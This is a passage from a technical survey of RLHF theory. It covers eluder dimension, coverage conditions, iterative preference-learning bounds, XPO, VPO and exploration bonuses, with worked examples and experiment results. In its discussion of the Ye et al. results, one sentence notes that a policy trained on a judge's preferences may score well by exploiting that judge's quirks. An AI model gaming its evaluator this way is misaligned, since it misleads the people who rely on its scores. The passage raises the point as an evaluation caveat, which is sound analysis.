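Russo and Van Roy extend the linear result to rewards of the form g(⟨θ, φ(x,a)⟩), where g is an increasing function. Their bound gains a factor of r², where r is the ratio of the steepest slope of g to the shallowest, so it becomes infinite if g is flat anywhere. A better proof would not remove this problem in general, because Li and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension can be exponential in the number of features when g is max{z, 0}, the ReLU function common in neural networks. A ReLU unit can be zero for all but a narrow range of feature directions, so it behaves like one of the 1,024 candidates, and the number of such ranges that fit in a space can grow exponentially with its dimension. Counting a neural network's weights is therefore enough to bound its covering number but not its eluder dimension.

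A large eluder dimension doesn't always make a problem hard, though, because it is a maximum over all sequences, including ones that no sensible algorithm would follow. Suppose there are 1,024 responses of different lengths, and the reward is 1 for every response above some unknown length, or for none at all. A result of Li and colleagues implies that the eluder dimension is at least 1,024, because a learner that starts with the shortest response and works upwards can be surprised at every step. But a learner could try the longest response first, since it earns the reward if any response does.

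### The eluder coefficient

Ye and colleagues use a version for whole policies, the eluder coefficient. Their ratio for a pair of policies π¹ and π² is

Γ_t(π¹,π²) = max over P of |average of P − P̂ under π¹ and π²| / √(λ + sum of the average (P − P̂)² in earlier rounds),

where P̂ is the current estimate and each earlier average uses that round's own two policies. The coefficient is the largest possible sum of min{1, Γ_t²}. Because the numerator averages before taking the absolute value, overestimates can cancel underestimates. This suits the purpose, since the value of a policy depends on its average win rate and not on any single comparison.

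The batch theorem sets T to at least twice the coefficient, so the average of min{1, Γ_t²} over the T rounds is at most 1/2. In at least one round, the squared out-of-sample error is therefore at most half the sum of λ and the in-sample error, which a large enough batch makes small.

Averaging does not help with the 1,024 candidates, because the maximum is taken over policies that include ones that almost always give the same response. For small λ, the coefficient is still above 1,000, and the theorem would require more than 2,000 rounds of retraining, compared with three in Ye and colleagues' own experiment.

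### Coverage as an alternative

Another approach is to assume that π0 collects the data and has good coverage. If π(a|x)/π0(a|x) is at most C for every response, the average squared error under π is at most C times the average under π0, because each response counts at most C times as much under π as under π0. For pairs of responses, the factor is C². Coverage conditions differ in which policies π must satisfy this bound on the ratio.

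| Condition | Policies with π/π0 ≤ C | What π0 must do |
|---|---|---|
| Global | All | Give every response to every prompt a probability of at least 1/C |
| Local (KL ball) | All whose average KL divergence from π0 is at most κ | Leave no response so rare that one of these policies could make it more than C times as likely |
| Single-policy | Only the best policy, π* | Give each response at least 1/C of its probability under π* |

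Global coverage is impractical for text. The probabilities under π0 sum to 1, so C must be at least the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^450 responses of 100 tokens.

Some offline methods still need data that cover every possible response. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove this for direct preference optimization (DPO) in *The Importance of Online Data*. DPO has no separate reward model and instead trains the policy so that (1/η)·log(π/π0) serves as the reward. Suppose π0 only ever gives responses A and B, and DPO's implied rewards for both are 0.05 too low. The difference between the two rewards is still correct, so the policy fits the comparisons perfectly. But at η = 2 it gives A and B a total probability of only e^(−0.1), or 90.5%. The other 9.5% can go to a response that π0 never gives, which makes the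 policy's KL divergence from π0 infinite.

A learner that fits a bounded reward and computes its Gibbs policy avoids this failure, because a response with zero probability under π0 also has zero probability under the Gibbs policy. Song and colleagues also added a KL penalty to DPO, which they estimated from the model's own samples without any new judgements. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 69 to 49 and the GPT-4-judged win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%.

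Song and colleagues prove that local coverage is enough for the learner with a bounded reward. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) adopts the same condition and notes that the local constant never exceeds the global one. However, the local constant may not be much smaller. If π0 gives a response a probability of 10^(−10), a policy with a KL divergence of 1 can raise this to about 0.05, a ratio of 500 million. The ratio for a policy that always gives that response is 10 billion. Song and colleagues warn that the ratio can be exponentially large, so they assume it is reasonably small.

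The restriction is weaker still because it limits the divergence averaged over prompts. With a million equally likely prompts and κ = 1, a policy can copy π0 on all but one prompt and have a divergence of up to a million on that one. It can then always answer that prompt with any one response whose probability under π0 is above e^(−1,000,000), so the local constant is practically the same as the global one.

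The KL ball contains the Gibbs policies, but it also contains policies with much larger ratios π/π0. For rewards between 0 and 1, exp(ηR) lies between 1 and e^η, so a Gibbs policy's ratio never exceeds e^η, whatever π0 is. This bound is 7.4 at η = 2 and about 22,000 at η = 10. Wang and colleagues use a ratio of this kind to avoid the eluder dimension. The argument requires exact optimization and bounded rewards, and the bound is weak at large η. Ye and colleagues cite RLHF training at Anthropic in which the average ratio rose above e^25, or about 70 billion.

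Single-policy coverage is the weakest of the three conditions. If π0 already gives mostly good responses, π* is close to π0 and C is near 1. But data on good responses may not show that the estimated reward is too high for some rare, bad response. The usual remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated reward wherever data are sparse. Song and colleagues note that earlier work proved a guarantee this way, but with an algorithm that requires too much computation for language models. They conjecture that the KL penalty alone cannot replace pessimism. With general preferences, the offline theorem of Ye and colleagues requires the data to cover π* against every possible opponent, since any of them might exploit an error in the estimate.

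All three conditions only compare probabilities. They don't account for what a learner can infer about one response's reward from another's, given the reward class. Zhao and colleagues' coverage condition does. It requires that the squared disagreement between any two candidate rewards, on any response, be at most D² times its average under π0. With the 1,024 candidates, direct ratings and a uniform π0, D² is about 512. For linear rewards, a well-chosen π0 brings D² down to order d, however many responses are possible. Coverability, a condition used for policy classes, similarly requires only that some distribution cover the class, which need not be π0. In practice, however, π0 comes from supervised fine-tuning and isn't chosen to make D² small. If some feature is 1 for one in a million responses under π0 and 0 for the rest, D² is at least a million.

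## What did the first analyses of the iterative loop prove?

If π0 rarely produces the responses that the learner overrates, comparing π0's own responses will not correct the mistake. In the first analyses of the KL-regularized loop, the learner therefore chooses which policies supply the responses. Xiong and colleagues analyzed the loop for Bradley–Terry rewards (ICML 2024), and Ye and colleagues extended the design to general preferences. Both groups prove that the loop finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε².

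### A main agent and an enhancer

Each round uses two policies, a main agent and an enhancer. The main agent is the best policy under the current estimate, either the Gibbs policy of the fitted reward or, for general preferences, the equilibrium policy of the fitted preference function. The learner chooses it without adding a bonus for uncertainty. The enhancer is the policy whose comparisons with the main agent are most uncertain given the data so far.

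For linear rewards, the uncertainty is again √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), where z is now the difference between the average features of the two policies' responses. Suppose the data contain 10,000 pairs that differ by one unit in length alone and 100 pairs that differ by one unit in formality alone. A unit difference in length then has an uncertainty of about 0.01, and a unit difference in formality about 0.1. The enhancer will therefore tend to differ from the main agent in formality, even if the current estimate gives formality no weight. For general preferences, Ye and colleagues use the ratio Γ from the eluder coefficient instead.

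Optimistic algorithms usually add the bonus to the estimated reward, so the policy that explores is also the one the developer wants to keep. With a separate enhancer, the bonus doesn't distort the main agent, and computing that agent remains an ordinary RLHF problem. Xiong and colleagues relate the idea to work on two-player games, which uses a similar pair of unequal players.

### How an error in the reward becomes a loss

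Let R* be the true reward, R̂ the fitted reward and π̂ the Gibbs policy of R̂. Xiong and colleagues start from the identity

J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_π*[R* − R̂] + E_π̂[R̂ − R*] − (1/η) · KL(π*‖π̂),

where E_π is the average over prompts and over responses from π. To derive it, add and subtract R̂ in the definition of the gap. What remains is the value of π* minus the value of π̂, both under the fitted reward. Since π̂ is the best policy for that reward, the formula for the Gibbs policy gives this difference as exactly −(1/η) · KL(π*‖π̂).

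The first term is positive if the learner underrates the best policy's responses, and the second is positive if the learner overrates its own. In the earlier example with η = 2, the true rewards were 1, 0.5 and 0, and the learner's estimates were 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The three terms are 0.265, −0.146 and −0.061, which add up to the gap of 0.057.

For linear rewards, the first two terms combine into the inner product of the parameter error, θ̂ − θ*, with the feature difference between π̂ and π*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most β times the uncertainty of the pair (π̂, π*), where β bounds the parameter error as measured on the labelled pairs. The learner cannot compute that uncertainty because π* is unknown. But the enhancer is chosen to maximize uncertainty relative to π̂, and π* is one of the candidates, so the pair the learner compares is at least as uncertain as (π̂, π*). The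 learner therefore collects informative data whenever the bound on the loss is large.

### The bounds for linear rewards

The batch online theorem of Xiong and colleagues is in an appendix to their paper. Its proof separates the number of rounds from the batch size.

1. The elliptical potential lemma limits the total squared uncertainty to about d·log T, up to other logarithmic factors. If T is about that large, the uncertainty is no more than a constant in at least one round.
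2. With m comparisons per batch, the parameter error in that round is about √(d/(γ²m)). Here γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)) is the slope of σ at a reward difference of B, where labels carry the least information.
3. The gap in that round is at most the product of the two, so a batch size of m = d/(γ²ε²) brings it down to order ε.

Running more rounds lets the learner cover comparisons it has not yet made, and larger batches reduce the noise in its estimates. The total number of comparisons is d²/(γ²ε²), up to constants and logarithmic factors.

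Xiong and colleagues define the number of rounds, T, as the smallest whole number with T ≥ d·log T. The proof requires the smallest value from which the inequality always holds, although the definition literally gives T = 1, because log 1 = 0. For d = 100, the proof requires 648 rounds. With B = 1 and ε = 0.1, each batch has about 259,000 comparisons, for a total of about 168 million, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

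A separate theorem, for one comparison per round, does bound cumulative regret. Each round's gap is at most β times its uncertainty, and the squared uncertainties add up to about d·log T. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the regret by about (d/γ)·√T, again up to constants and logarithms. For d = 100 and B = 1, this expression averages less than 1 per round only after about 260,000 comparisons. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is of little use before then.

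The theorem also bounds the average regret of the two policies, provided that the enhancer stays within a confidence set. A policy π belongs to this set if (1/η) · KL(π‖π̂) is at most β times the uncertainty of the pair (π, π̂). The best policy is in the set with high probability. As the uncertainty shrinks, the enhancer must stay closer to the main agent, so the enhancer's loss shrinks too. If only the main agent's performance matters, the learner can choose the enhancer without this restriction.

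### Starting from an existing dataset

The hybrid theorem in the main text doesn't require a search for an enhancer. The second response always comes from a fixed policy π_ref, and the learner starts with previously collected comparisons. The feature difference between π̂ and π* splits into the difference between π̂ and π_ref, which the online comparisons measure directly, and the difference between π_ref and π*, which they might never measure.

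Xiong and colleagues therefore assume that the offline data cover the second difference. More precisely, its uncertainty under the offline data must be at most C_cov · (mT)^(α−1), for some constant C_cov and some α between 0 and 1. With T chosen as before, the gap in some round is then at most about

√(d/(γ²m)) + β · C_cov · (mT)^(α−1) − (1/η) · KL(π*‖π̂).

The theorem in the main text has d² under the root, but the restatement in the appendix has d, which is what the proof supports.

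The value of α depends on how much offline data there is. If the offline dataset is about as large as the online one, α is about 1/2, and the coverage term falls as 1/√(mT). The total number of comparisons needed is then of order (d² + d·C_cov²)/(γ²ε²). If the size of the offline dataset is only about the square root of the online one's, α is about 3/4, and halving the coverage term takes 16 times as many online comparisons. Xiong and colleagues cite Llama 2 as an example of comparable sizes, since Meta added 1.4 million online comparisons to its initial 1.5 million. The offline data must also contain information about how π* differs from π_ref. Xiong and colleagues add that the bound is probably conservative, since it does not account for the online data improving this coverage.

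### The theorem for general preferences

Let |P| be the number of preference functions in the finite class of Ye and colleagues, and let d now be the eluder coefficient of this class. Their theorem sets the number of rounds T to the smallest number that is at least 2d, and the batch size to

m = 18T · log(2T|P|/δ)/ε².

With probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of the T main agents then has a Nash gap of at most ε. The proof resembles the linear one, except that an unknown opponent replaces the unknown π*.

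1. Let π̂ be the main agent and π̃ the opponent that does best against it in the true game. The Nash gap is 1/2 minus the true value of π̂ against π̃.
2. Since π̂ is the equilibrium policy of the estimated game, its estimated value against π̃ is at least 1/2. It is in fact 1/2 + (1/η) · KL(π̃‖π̂), because π̃ gives up that much by deviating.
3. The Nash gap is therefore at most the error in the estimated win rate of π̂ against π̃, minus the KL term. That error is at most β times the uncertainty of the pair.
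4. The learner doesn't know π̃, but it chose the enhancer to maximize uncertainty. The pair it compares is at least as uncertain as (π̂, π̃).
5. Since T is at least 2d, min{1, Γ²} averages at most 1/2 over the rounds. In the round with the smallest Γ, the batch size makes β small enough for the gap to be at most ε.

At most half of the rounds can have Γ of 1 or more. The rest meet the bound with the same constants, so at least half of the main agents are ε-good.

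Suppose the eluder coefficient is 100, which makes T = 200, and there are a million candidates, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. If the KL penalty is negligible, this ε means the learned policy wins at least 40% of comparisons against any opponent. The logarithm is 22.8, so the method needs 8.2 million comparisons per batch and 1.6 billion in total. The table also shows the effect of changing one quantity at a time.

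| Eluder coefficient | Candidates | ε | Comparisons per batch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁶ | 0.1 | 8.2 million | 1.6 billion |
| 100 | 10¹² | 0.1 | 13.2 million | 2.6 billion |
| 200 | 10⁶ | 0.1 | 16.9 million | 6.8 billion |
| 100 | 10⁶ | 0.01 | 821 million | 164 billion |

Squaring the number of candidates adds about 60% to the total, while doubling the eluder coefficient quadruples it. The total in the last row is optimistic because the coefficient can grow as ε shrinks. Even the total in the first row is more than a thousand times the number of online comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2.

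Much of this total seems to come from the method of proof. Ye and colleagues relate the measured errors to the expected errors one batch at a time, which adds a term of log(2T|P|/δ)/m for each of the T batches. Applying one concentration inequality to all the batches together would add such a term only once and remove the factor T from the batch size. The total in the first row would then be around 10 million, depending on the constants. The linear case also suggests that the factor is avoidable. T and log |P| both grow roughly in proportion to the number of features in that case, so the required total is proportional to the cube of the number of features in the theorem of Ye and colleagues, but only to the square in the result of Xiong and colleagues.

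### Is this a square-root regret bound?

The theorem of Ye and colleagues gives a sample complexity of 1/ε², which is a weaker result than a regret bound proportional to √T. Such a regret bound would imply that sample complexity, but the converse doesn't hold.

With the theorem's settings, Γ can be 1 or more in up to half of the rounds. For ε = 0.1, Γ can be as large as 30 in these rounds, and the resulting bound on the Nash gap is about 1, which is useless. The theorem therefore allows a large loss on half of all comparisons, and regret that grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

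A learner could instead run the procedure once and then keep using a good policy. If training takes C/ε² comparisons and the learner then loses ε on each later one, its regret over n comparisons is at most about C/ε² + εn. Choosing ε of order (C/n)^(1/3) minimizes this bound and gives regret of order n^(2/3), which is still worse than √n.

The same ingredients do give square-root regret under a different schedule, with one comparison per round. Each gap is then at most β times the uncertainty, and β² is of order log |P| if the concentration argument covers all rounds together. Excluding the rounds where Γ is 1 or more, of which there are at most d, the gaps add up to about √(T·d·log |P|). Xiong and colleagues carry out this kind of calculation for linear rewards, but Ye and colleagues do not state a version for general preferences, so "√T regret" fairly describes what their technique can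 prove but not their theorem.

Either way, the bound applies only to the main agent, although half of the responses come from the enhancer. Ye and colleagues also analyse an enhancer restricted to a confidence set. If |log(π/π0)| is at most B for every policy in the class, they show that the enhancer's gap is of order √ε, with a batch size that grows as B⁴. So when the main agent is guaranteed to be within 0.01 of the best, the enhancer is guaranteed to be within only about 0.1, ignoring constants.

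A validation set may also fail to identify a good round, because win rates against a few fixed opponents don't measure the Nash gap, which depends on the strongest possible opponent. The proof bounds the gap by β times the round's computed uncertainty, so an alternative is to keep the main agent from the round where that uncertainty is smallest.

### Why the rate stays at 1/ε²

Both proofs keep the negative KL term until the last line. Xiong and colleagues also include it in their theorems, while Ye and colleagues drop it from the final statement. Neither group uses it to choose the batch size m. Without it, the bound is the product of an estimation error that shrinks as 1/√m and an uncertainty known only to be below a constant, so reducing the bound to ε takes m proportional to 1/ε².

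The actual loss falls faster, because a better estimate also brings π̂ closer to π*. In the example with three responses, suppose the learner halves its error on A by estimating the reward as 0.75 instead of 0.5. The first two terms of the decomposition together fall from 0.118 to 0.031, and the gap falls from 0.057 to 0.015, so both shrink to about a quarter. A bound that multiplies the error by a fixed uncertainty only halves, because it allows for the two policies staying as far apart as before.

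The loss is much smaller than the product because of the KL term. If π̂ and π* are far apart, the term subtracts a large amount, and if they are close, their feature difference is small. Later analyses use this to reduce the number of comparisons to about 1/ε.

### What the experiments ran instead

Neither group ran the algorithm it analysed on a language model. Even the main agent is hard to implement, because exact sampling from a Gibbs policy is usually impractical. Rejection sampling, for example, is exact, but it accepts a response drawn from π0 with probability exp(η(R − R_max)), where R_max is the highest possible reward. At η = 10, it accepts a response whose reward is 1 below the maximum with probability of about 0.00005. Xiong and colleagues therefore approximate the Gibbs policy with DPO.

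The enhancer is harder still, since a neural network has no simple formula for uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues report finding no practical approximation, so their online experiment follows the hybrid design and takes second responses from the initial model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 25,000 offline comparisons and then 52,000 online ones, over three iterations, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The final model averaged a reward of 2.67, compared with 2.15 for offline DPO with the same total number of comparisons. However, an offline method that trained on its own samples, labelled by a learned reward model, reached 2.59 with no new judgements. Most of the improvement over DPO therefore didn't require online feedback. The online model's responses also grew from an average length of 161 after the first iteration to 263 after the third, which Xiong and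 colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the gain.

Ye and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, after supervised fine-tuning. To judge responses, they used a preference model based on Llama 3 8B and trained on about 700,000 comparisons from public datasets. In each of three iterations, they refitted a preference model to all the comparisons so far and trained a new policy from π0.

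To approximate the equilibrium policy, Ye and colleagues used a self-play version of IPO, a relative of DPO. DPO keeps widening the gap in log(π/π0) between the preferred and rejected responses, whereas IPO pulls this gap towards a fixed target. In self-play IPO, the current policy generates the responses and the fitted preference model labels them. The exact minimizer of its loss is the equilibrium policy. However, they divided each log-probability by the length of the response because training usually failed to converge otherwise, and the result about the minimizer doesn't cover this modified loss.

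In practice, the enhancer was the tournament winner among four responses from the main agent. This favours quality over uncertainty and keeps the enhancer close to the main agent. The KL divergence between the two is at most about log 4 − 3/4 = 0.64 if the ranking follows a fixed reward. Choosing among four samples also makes no response more than four times as likely as it was under the main agent. A one-in-a-million response would therefore still almost never appear, whereas the enhancer in the theorem could give it a much higher probability.

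| Model | Win rate against offline IPO (Llama-based judge) | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4 judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.12 | 4.63% |
| Offline DPO | 0.41 | 9.33% |
| Offline IPO | 0.50 | 9.36% |
| Online, three iterations | 0.78 | 17.67% |

The first column reports results on 3,000 held-out prompts, scored by the same judge that labelled the training data. A model trained on that judge's preferences should score well here, even if it does so by exploiting the judge's quirks. The AlpacaEval 2 result is better evidence of a general improvement because it used a different judge and a different source of prompts. But the two judges are not fully independent, because the Llama-based judge was trained partly on UltraFeedback, a dataset with GPT-4 ratings. Ye and colleagues report no error bars and, citing the cost, did not test for statistical significance, so the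 variation between training runs is unknown.

Hoang Tran's method, which Xiong and colleagues also discuss, compares the best of four responses with the worst of four. This increases the difference between the two responses while keeping both close to the current model, but it doesn't measure uncertainty either.

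## What changes when the learner searches over policies instead of rewards?

In the first analyses, the learner fits a reward or preference function and then computes a policy from it, but their experiments used DPO or a related method, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Later analyses study this direct approach, in which the learner searches a class of policies Π. The central assumption becomes that Π contains π*, the best regularized policy, and in the bounds log|Π| replaces the logarithm of the number of reward functions.

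### How a policy implies a reward

As derived earlier, the reward behind a Gibbs policy is R(a) = (1/η) · log(π_R(a)/π0(a)) + (1/η) · log Z. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two rewards are subtracted. Any policy π therefore predicts that a beats b with probability

σ((1/η) · log(π(a)/π0(a)) − (1/η) · log(π(b)/π0(b))).

DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), chooses the policy that makes the labels most likely. In the earlier example with three responses and η = 2, the Gibbs policy implies rewards of 0.486, −0.014 and −0.514. These are the true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, each reduced by (1/η) · log Z = 0.514.

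Rafailov and colleagues prove that the correspondence is one-to-one if π0 gives every response a positive probability. Among rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has the form (1/η) · log(π/π0). Assuming that Π contains π* is therefore the same as assuming that the implied rewards include the true one, up to such constants. The finite-class proof then applies unchanged, and the total squared error in the predicted win probabilities is at most 2·log(|Π|/δ).

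An infinite policy class needs a net in log-probabilities. If the log-probabilities of two policies differ by at most ηε on every response, their implied rewards differ by at most ε. Two policies can agree on nearly all of their output and still differ by a factor of a million on one rare response, so closeness in ordinary probability is not enough. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so small differences at each token can add up over a long text.

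### When is a policy class just a reward class rewritten?

A learner can turn any reward class into a policy class by taking the Gibbs policy of each reward. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) does this for some of its examples. The policy class has at most as many members as the reward class, and fewer if some rewards differ only by a function of the prompt. Linear rewards become log-linear policies with the same d parameters. In these cases, searching over policies is statistically no harder than searching over rewards.

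In practice, however, Π is usually a neural network architecture with adjustable weights. A reward model only has to score the finished text, but a language model generates one token at a time. To sample from the Gibbs policy, it must account for how good the finished response is likely to be after each possible next token. *From r to Q* (2024) describes a language model trained with DPO as a Q-function, which values each next step by what can follow it.

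Suppose a prompt gives the product of two large primes, and the reward is 1 for the correct factors. Computing the reward takes one multiplication, but the best policy has to factor the number. Representing this policy may require a far larger architecture than representing the reward, and log|Π| is the logarithm of the number of policies the architecture can represent. With 16-bit weights, log|Π| can be as large as 89 billion for an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 4.4 billion for a preference model of 0.4 billion parameters.

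A smaller architecture may not contain π*. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the implied rewards of a log-linear policy class are too limited to fit the preferences, so DPO returns π0. In the same example, fitting a reward from a larger class and then optimizing over the same policies gives a strictly better policy.

General preferences can require even stronger assumptions about Π. The main theorem of *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) assumes that Π contains the exact target of each round's update, and this target depends on the previous policy. A relaxed version allows exceptions close to the equilibrium but adds an error term.

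### Exploratory Preference Optimization

The algorithm of Xie and colleagues, XPO, adds one term to DPO. In each round, the current policy writes the first response and π0 writes the second, ã. The learner then chooses the policy in Π that minimizes

(DPO loss on all comparisons so far) + α · (sum of log π(ã) over all of π0's responses so far),

where α is a small positive number. The extra term favours policies that make π0's responses less likely. This is a form of optimism, because (1/η) · log(π/π0) equals the reward that π implies minus the best value achievable under that reward. A policy that gives π0's responses low probability is therefore one whose implied reward promises a large improvement over π0.

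Suppose η = 10, and π0 gives a stock answer 99% of the time and an unfamiliar one 1% of the time. Under one candidate reward, the two answers are equally good, and the Gibbs policy is π0. Under the other, the unfamiliar answer is better by 1, and the Gibbs policy gives it 99.6% of the time. If the judge has only compared the stock answer with itself, both candidates fit the data equally well. But the average log-probability of π0's responses is −0.06 under the first policy and −5.36 under the second, so XPO chooses the second, which has the lower value, and tries the unfamiliar answer.

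If the unfamiliar answer is no better, each comparison lowers the second candidate's log-likelihood relative to the first's by 0.12 on average. The learner then returns to the first candidate, provided α is below about 0.022. With a larger α, the bonus would outweigh the evidence no matter how much data the learner collected. In the theorem, α shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

Xie and colleagues also prove that online DPO can fail without the bonus. For any η above about 11.5, there is a problem with two responses where, with constant probability, every policy it produces in the first ½ · e^(η/8) rounds is at least 1/8 below the best value. That is about 6 rounds at η = 20 and about 134,000 at η = 100.

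The proof for XPO starts from an identity. Writing R̂ for the reward (1/η) · log(π/π0) that π implies, and R* for the true one,

J(π*) − J(π) = (1/η) · E_π0[log π − log π*] + E_π[R̂ − R*] − E_π0[R̂ − R*].

The bonus controls the first term. The other two terms together are the error in the predicted reward difference between a response from π and one from π0. The judge compares a pair of this kind in each round. The remaining task is to relate the errors on earlier policies' responses to the error on the next policy's responses.

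### Coverability and the XPO theorem

For that step, Xie and colleagues use coverability in place of the eluder dimension. The coverability coefficient C_cov is the smallest number C for which some distribution μ satisfies π(a|x) ≤ C · μ(a|x) for every policy in Π and every response. The learner doesn't need to know μ, which appears only in the proof. With a single prompt, the best μ gives each response a probability proportional to the highest probability any policy in Π gives it, and C_cov is the sum of these highest probabilities. It never exceeds the number of responses or the number of policies. With two responses, it is at most 2, even if π0 almost never gives one of them.

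The earlier example has 1,024 candidate rewards, each favouring a different response, and a uniform π0. C_cov for the corresponding Gibbs policies is 7.3 at η = 2 and 979 at η = 10. The eluder dimension of the reward class is at least 1,023 in both cases.

Let B be the range of the true rewards, and suppose |log(π/π0)| ≤ ηV for every policy in Π. With α tuned as the theorem requires, the best of the XPO policies has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a gap of at most a constant times

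(V + B) · e^(2B) · √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · (log T)² / T).

| Factor | Source |
|---|---|
| 1/√T | The square-root rate, as in the first analyses |
| log(\|Π\|T/δ) | The finite-class argument, applied to every round |
| C_cov | The step from earlier policies' responses to the next policy's |
| (log T)² | One logarithm from the coverability argument and one from adding up the rounds |
| V + B | The size of the implied and true rewards |
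| e^(2B) | The flatness of σ at large reward differences |

The proof bounds the average gap over all rounds, so it also gives regret of order √T for the policies that generate the first responses. The bound has no separate factor that grows with η, although C_cov can grow with η. If C_cov stays small, the learner can weaken the penalty as T grows and still have a guarantee on reward alone.

Even in the small example of 1,024 candidates at η = 10, with V = B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the expression falls to 0.1 only after about 580 billion comparisons, and the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. Comparing every response with the stock answer 1,000 times, about a million comparisons in total, would identify the right one.

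The bonus also makes the optimization problem non-convex, even for log-linear policies, and Xie and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as η grows. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with the bonus (XPO) and without it (iterative DPO). XPO scored 29.35 on a version of AlpacaEval 2 that adjusts for response length, and iterative DPO scored 27.33. They caution that repeated runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, so the gain may be noise.

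### Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization

In the same month, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) derived almost the same loss starting from rewards in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. Their method, VPO, chooses the reward that maximizes the log-likelihood plus α times the best achievable value under that reward. This problem has no solution as stated, because adding a constant to every reward raises the value without changing the likelihood. They therefore require the average reward under a fixed calibration policy π_cal to be zero. The best achievable value then equals −(1/η) times the average of log(π/π0) under π_cal. If π_cal is π0, this is the XPO bonus up to scale. Reversing the sign of the bonus gives a pessimistic method for offline training.

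VPO differs from XPO in drawing both responses from the current policy. For linear rewards with d features and parameters of length at most B, its regret bound is of order

e^(2B + ηB) · √(κdT),

where κ is the largest ratio of π_cal to π0. With B = κ = 1, d = 100 and η = 10, this expression averages less than 1 per round only after about 2.6 trillion comparisons. The exponential dependence on η may not be only a weakness of the proof. Xie and colleagues note that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration at large η, even if π0 has good coverage.

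Cen and colleagues also tested VPO on a problem with ten responses, averaging over 50 runs. With a suitable α, its regret was slightly higher than that of plain maximum likelihood for the first 100 rounds and lower in the long run.

### Do these bonuses push exploration the wrong way?

Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in a lemma of *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that existing bonuses have no effect under the KL penalty, although the paper argues that they steer the learner back towards responses that π0 already favours. The proof writes the reward as (1/η) · log(π/π0) and substitutes it into the formula for the best achievable value. This gives (1/η) · log of the average of π/π0 under π0, which is (1/η) · log 1 = 0 for every policy.

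The algebra is correct, but the result comes from the choice of reward level. Among all the rewards with the same Gibbs policy, (1/η) · log(π/π0) is the one with log Z = 0. Since the best achievable value is (1/η) · log Z, it is the same for every candidate, and an optimism bonus cannot favor one over another. VPO's calibration avoids this. If every candidate reward averages zero under π0, then π0 has a value of zero. The best achievable value is therefore at least zero, and equals zero only if π0 is the best policy, so a bonus for high value pushes the learner away from π0.

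The bonus does pull the policy towards π0 when Li, Oh and Li replace the KL penalty with certain others, such as the forward KL divergence, KL(π0‖π). With their substitution, the bonus is then largest at π = π0. Calibrating at π0 removes this problem too, since that argument doesn't depend on the form of the penalty. Their broadest theorem also covers the Pearson χ² divergence, but for that penalty the theorem is wrong even with their substitution. The bonus is then, up to constants, the average of (π/π0)² under π0, which is smallest at π0. In the proof, they find a stationary point and treat it as a maximum.

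The criticism also does not invalidate the XPO theorem. Li, Oh and Li set out a condition for optimism and accept that the losses XPO and VPO use in practice satisfy it. They do identify a gap between VPO's theory, which averages over responses from a fixed calibration policy, and its implementation, which averages over rejected responses. However, they also restrict the bonus to rejected responses in their own experiments.

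The proposed repair, the General Exploratory Bonus, averages a decreasing function of π(a|x), such as −π or 1/π, over responses from π0. If the current policy gives two responses equal probability, the bonus puts stronger downward pressure on the one that is more likely under π0. This satisfies the paper's condition on the sign of a derivative, but the paper proves no bound on regret or sample complexity. Rarity under π0 is also a crude measure of uncertainty, because it stays the same even after the judge has compared a response a thousand times. XPO's bonus has the same limitation, but its theorem specifies how small α must be for the data to outweigh the bonus.

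The experiments are more encouraging. With a Llama 3 8B model and the KL penalty, three versions of the new bonus averaged win rates of 73.9% to 74.6% against the starting model over five runs, compared with 72.9% for iterative DPO. The difference was statistically significant for two of the three. The gains were larger on mathematics, where Li, Oh and Li trained on 12,000 problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of problems solved within 16 attempts was about 62% with the new bonus and 56.9% with DPO. They did not test XPO or VPO on these problems, so the results support using some bonus but don't show that the new one is better than those two methods.

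### How one round can improve the next round's coverage

XPO and VPO add a bonus because π0 may cover good responses poorly. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study online DPO without one. In each round, the current policy writes both responses for a batch of n comparisons, and the learner fits the next policy to that batch alone. They make four assumptions:

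- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The best policy π* is log-linear, proportional to π0 · exp(⟨θ*, φ⟩), with θ* within a known distance r0 of zero.
- Responses from π* vary in every feature direction, with a variance of at least λ.
- Coverage worsens in a regular way as the policy moves away from π*.

The coverage measure C(r) is the largest ratio, in any feature direction, of the variance under π* to the variance under a policy whose parameters are within r of θ*. It equals 1 at r = 0 and is at most e^(2r). If the current parameters are within r of θ*, the squared error after the next batch is at most about C(r)/n, times factors that don't depend on r. A smaller error therefore improves the coverage of the next batch, which reduces the error further.

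For example, suppose C(r) = e^(2r), the starting distance is 5, and the batch is just large enough for the first round to halve that distance.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage factor | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,026 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 148 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 1.04 | 0.017 |

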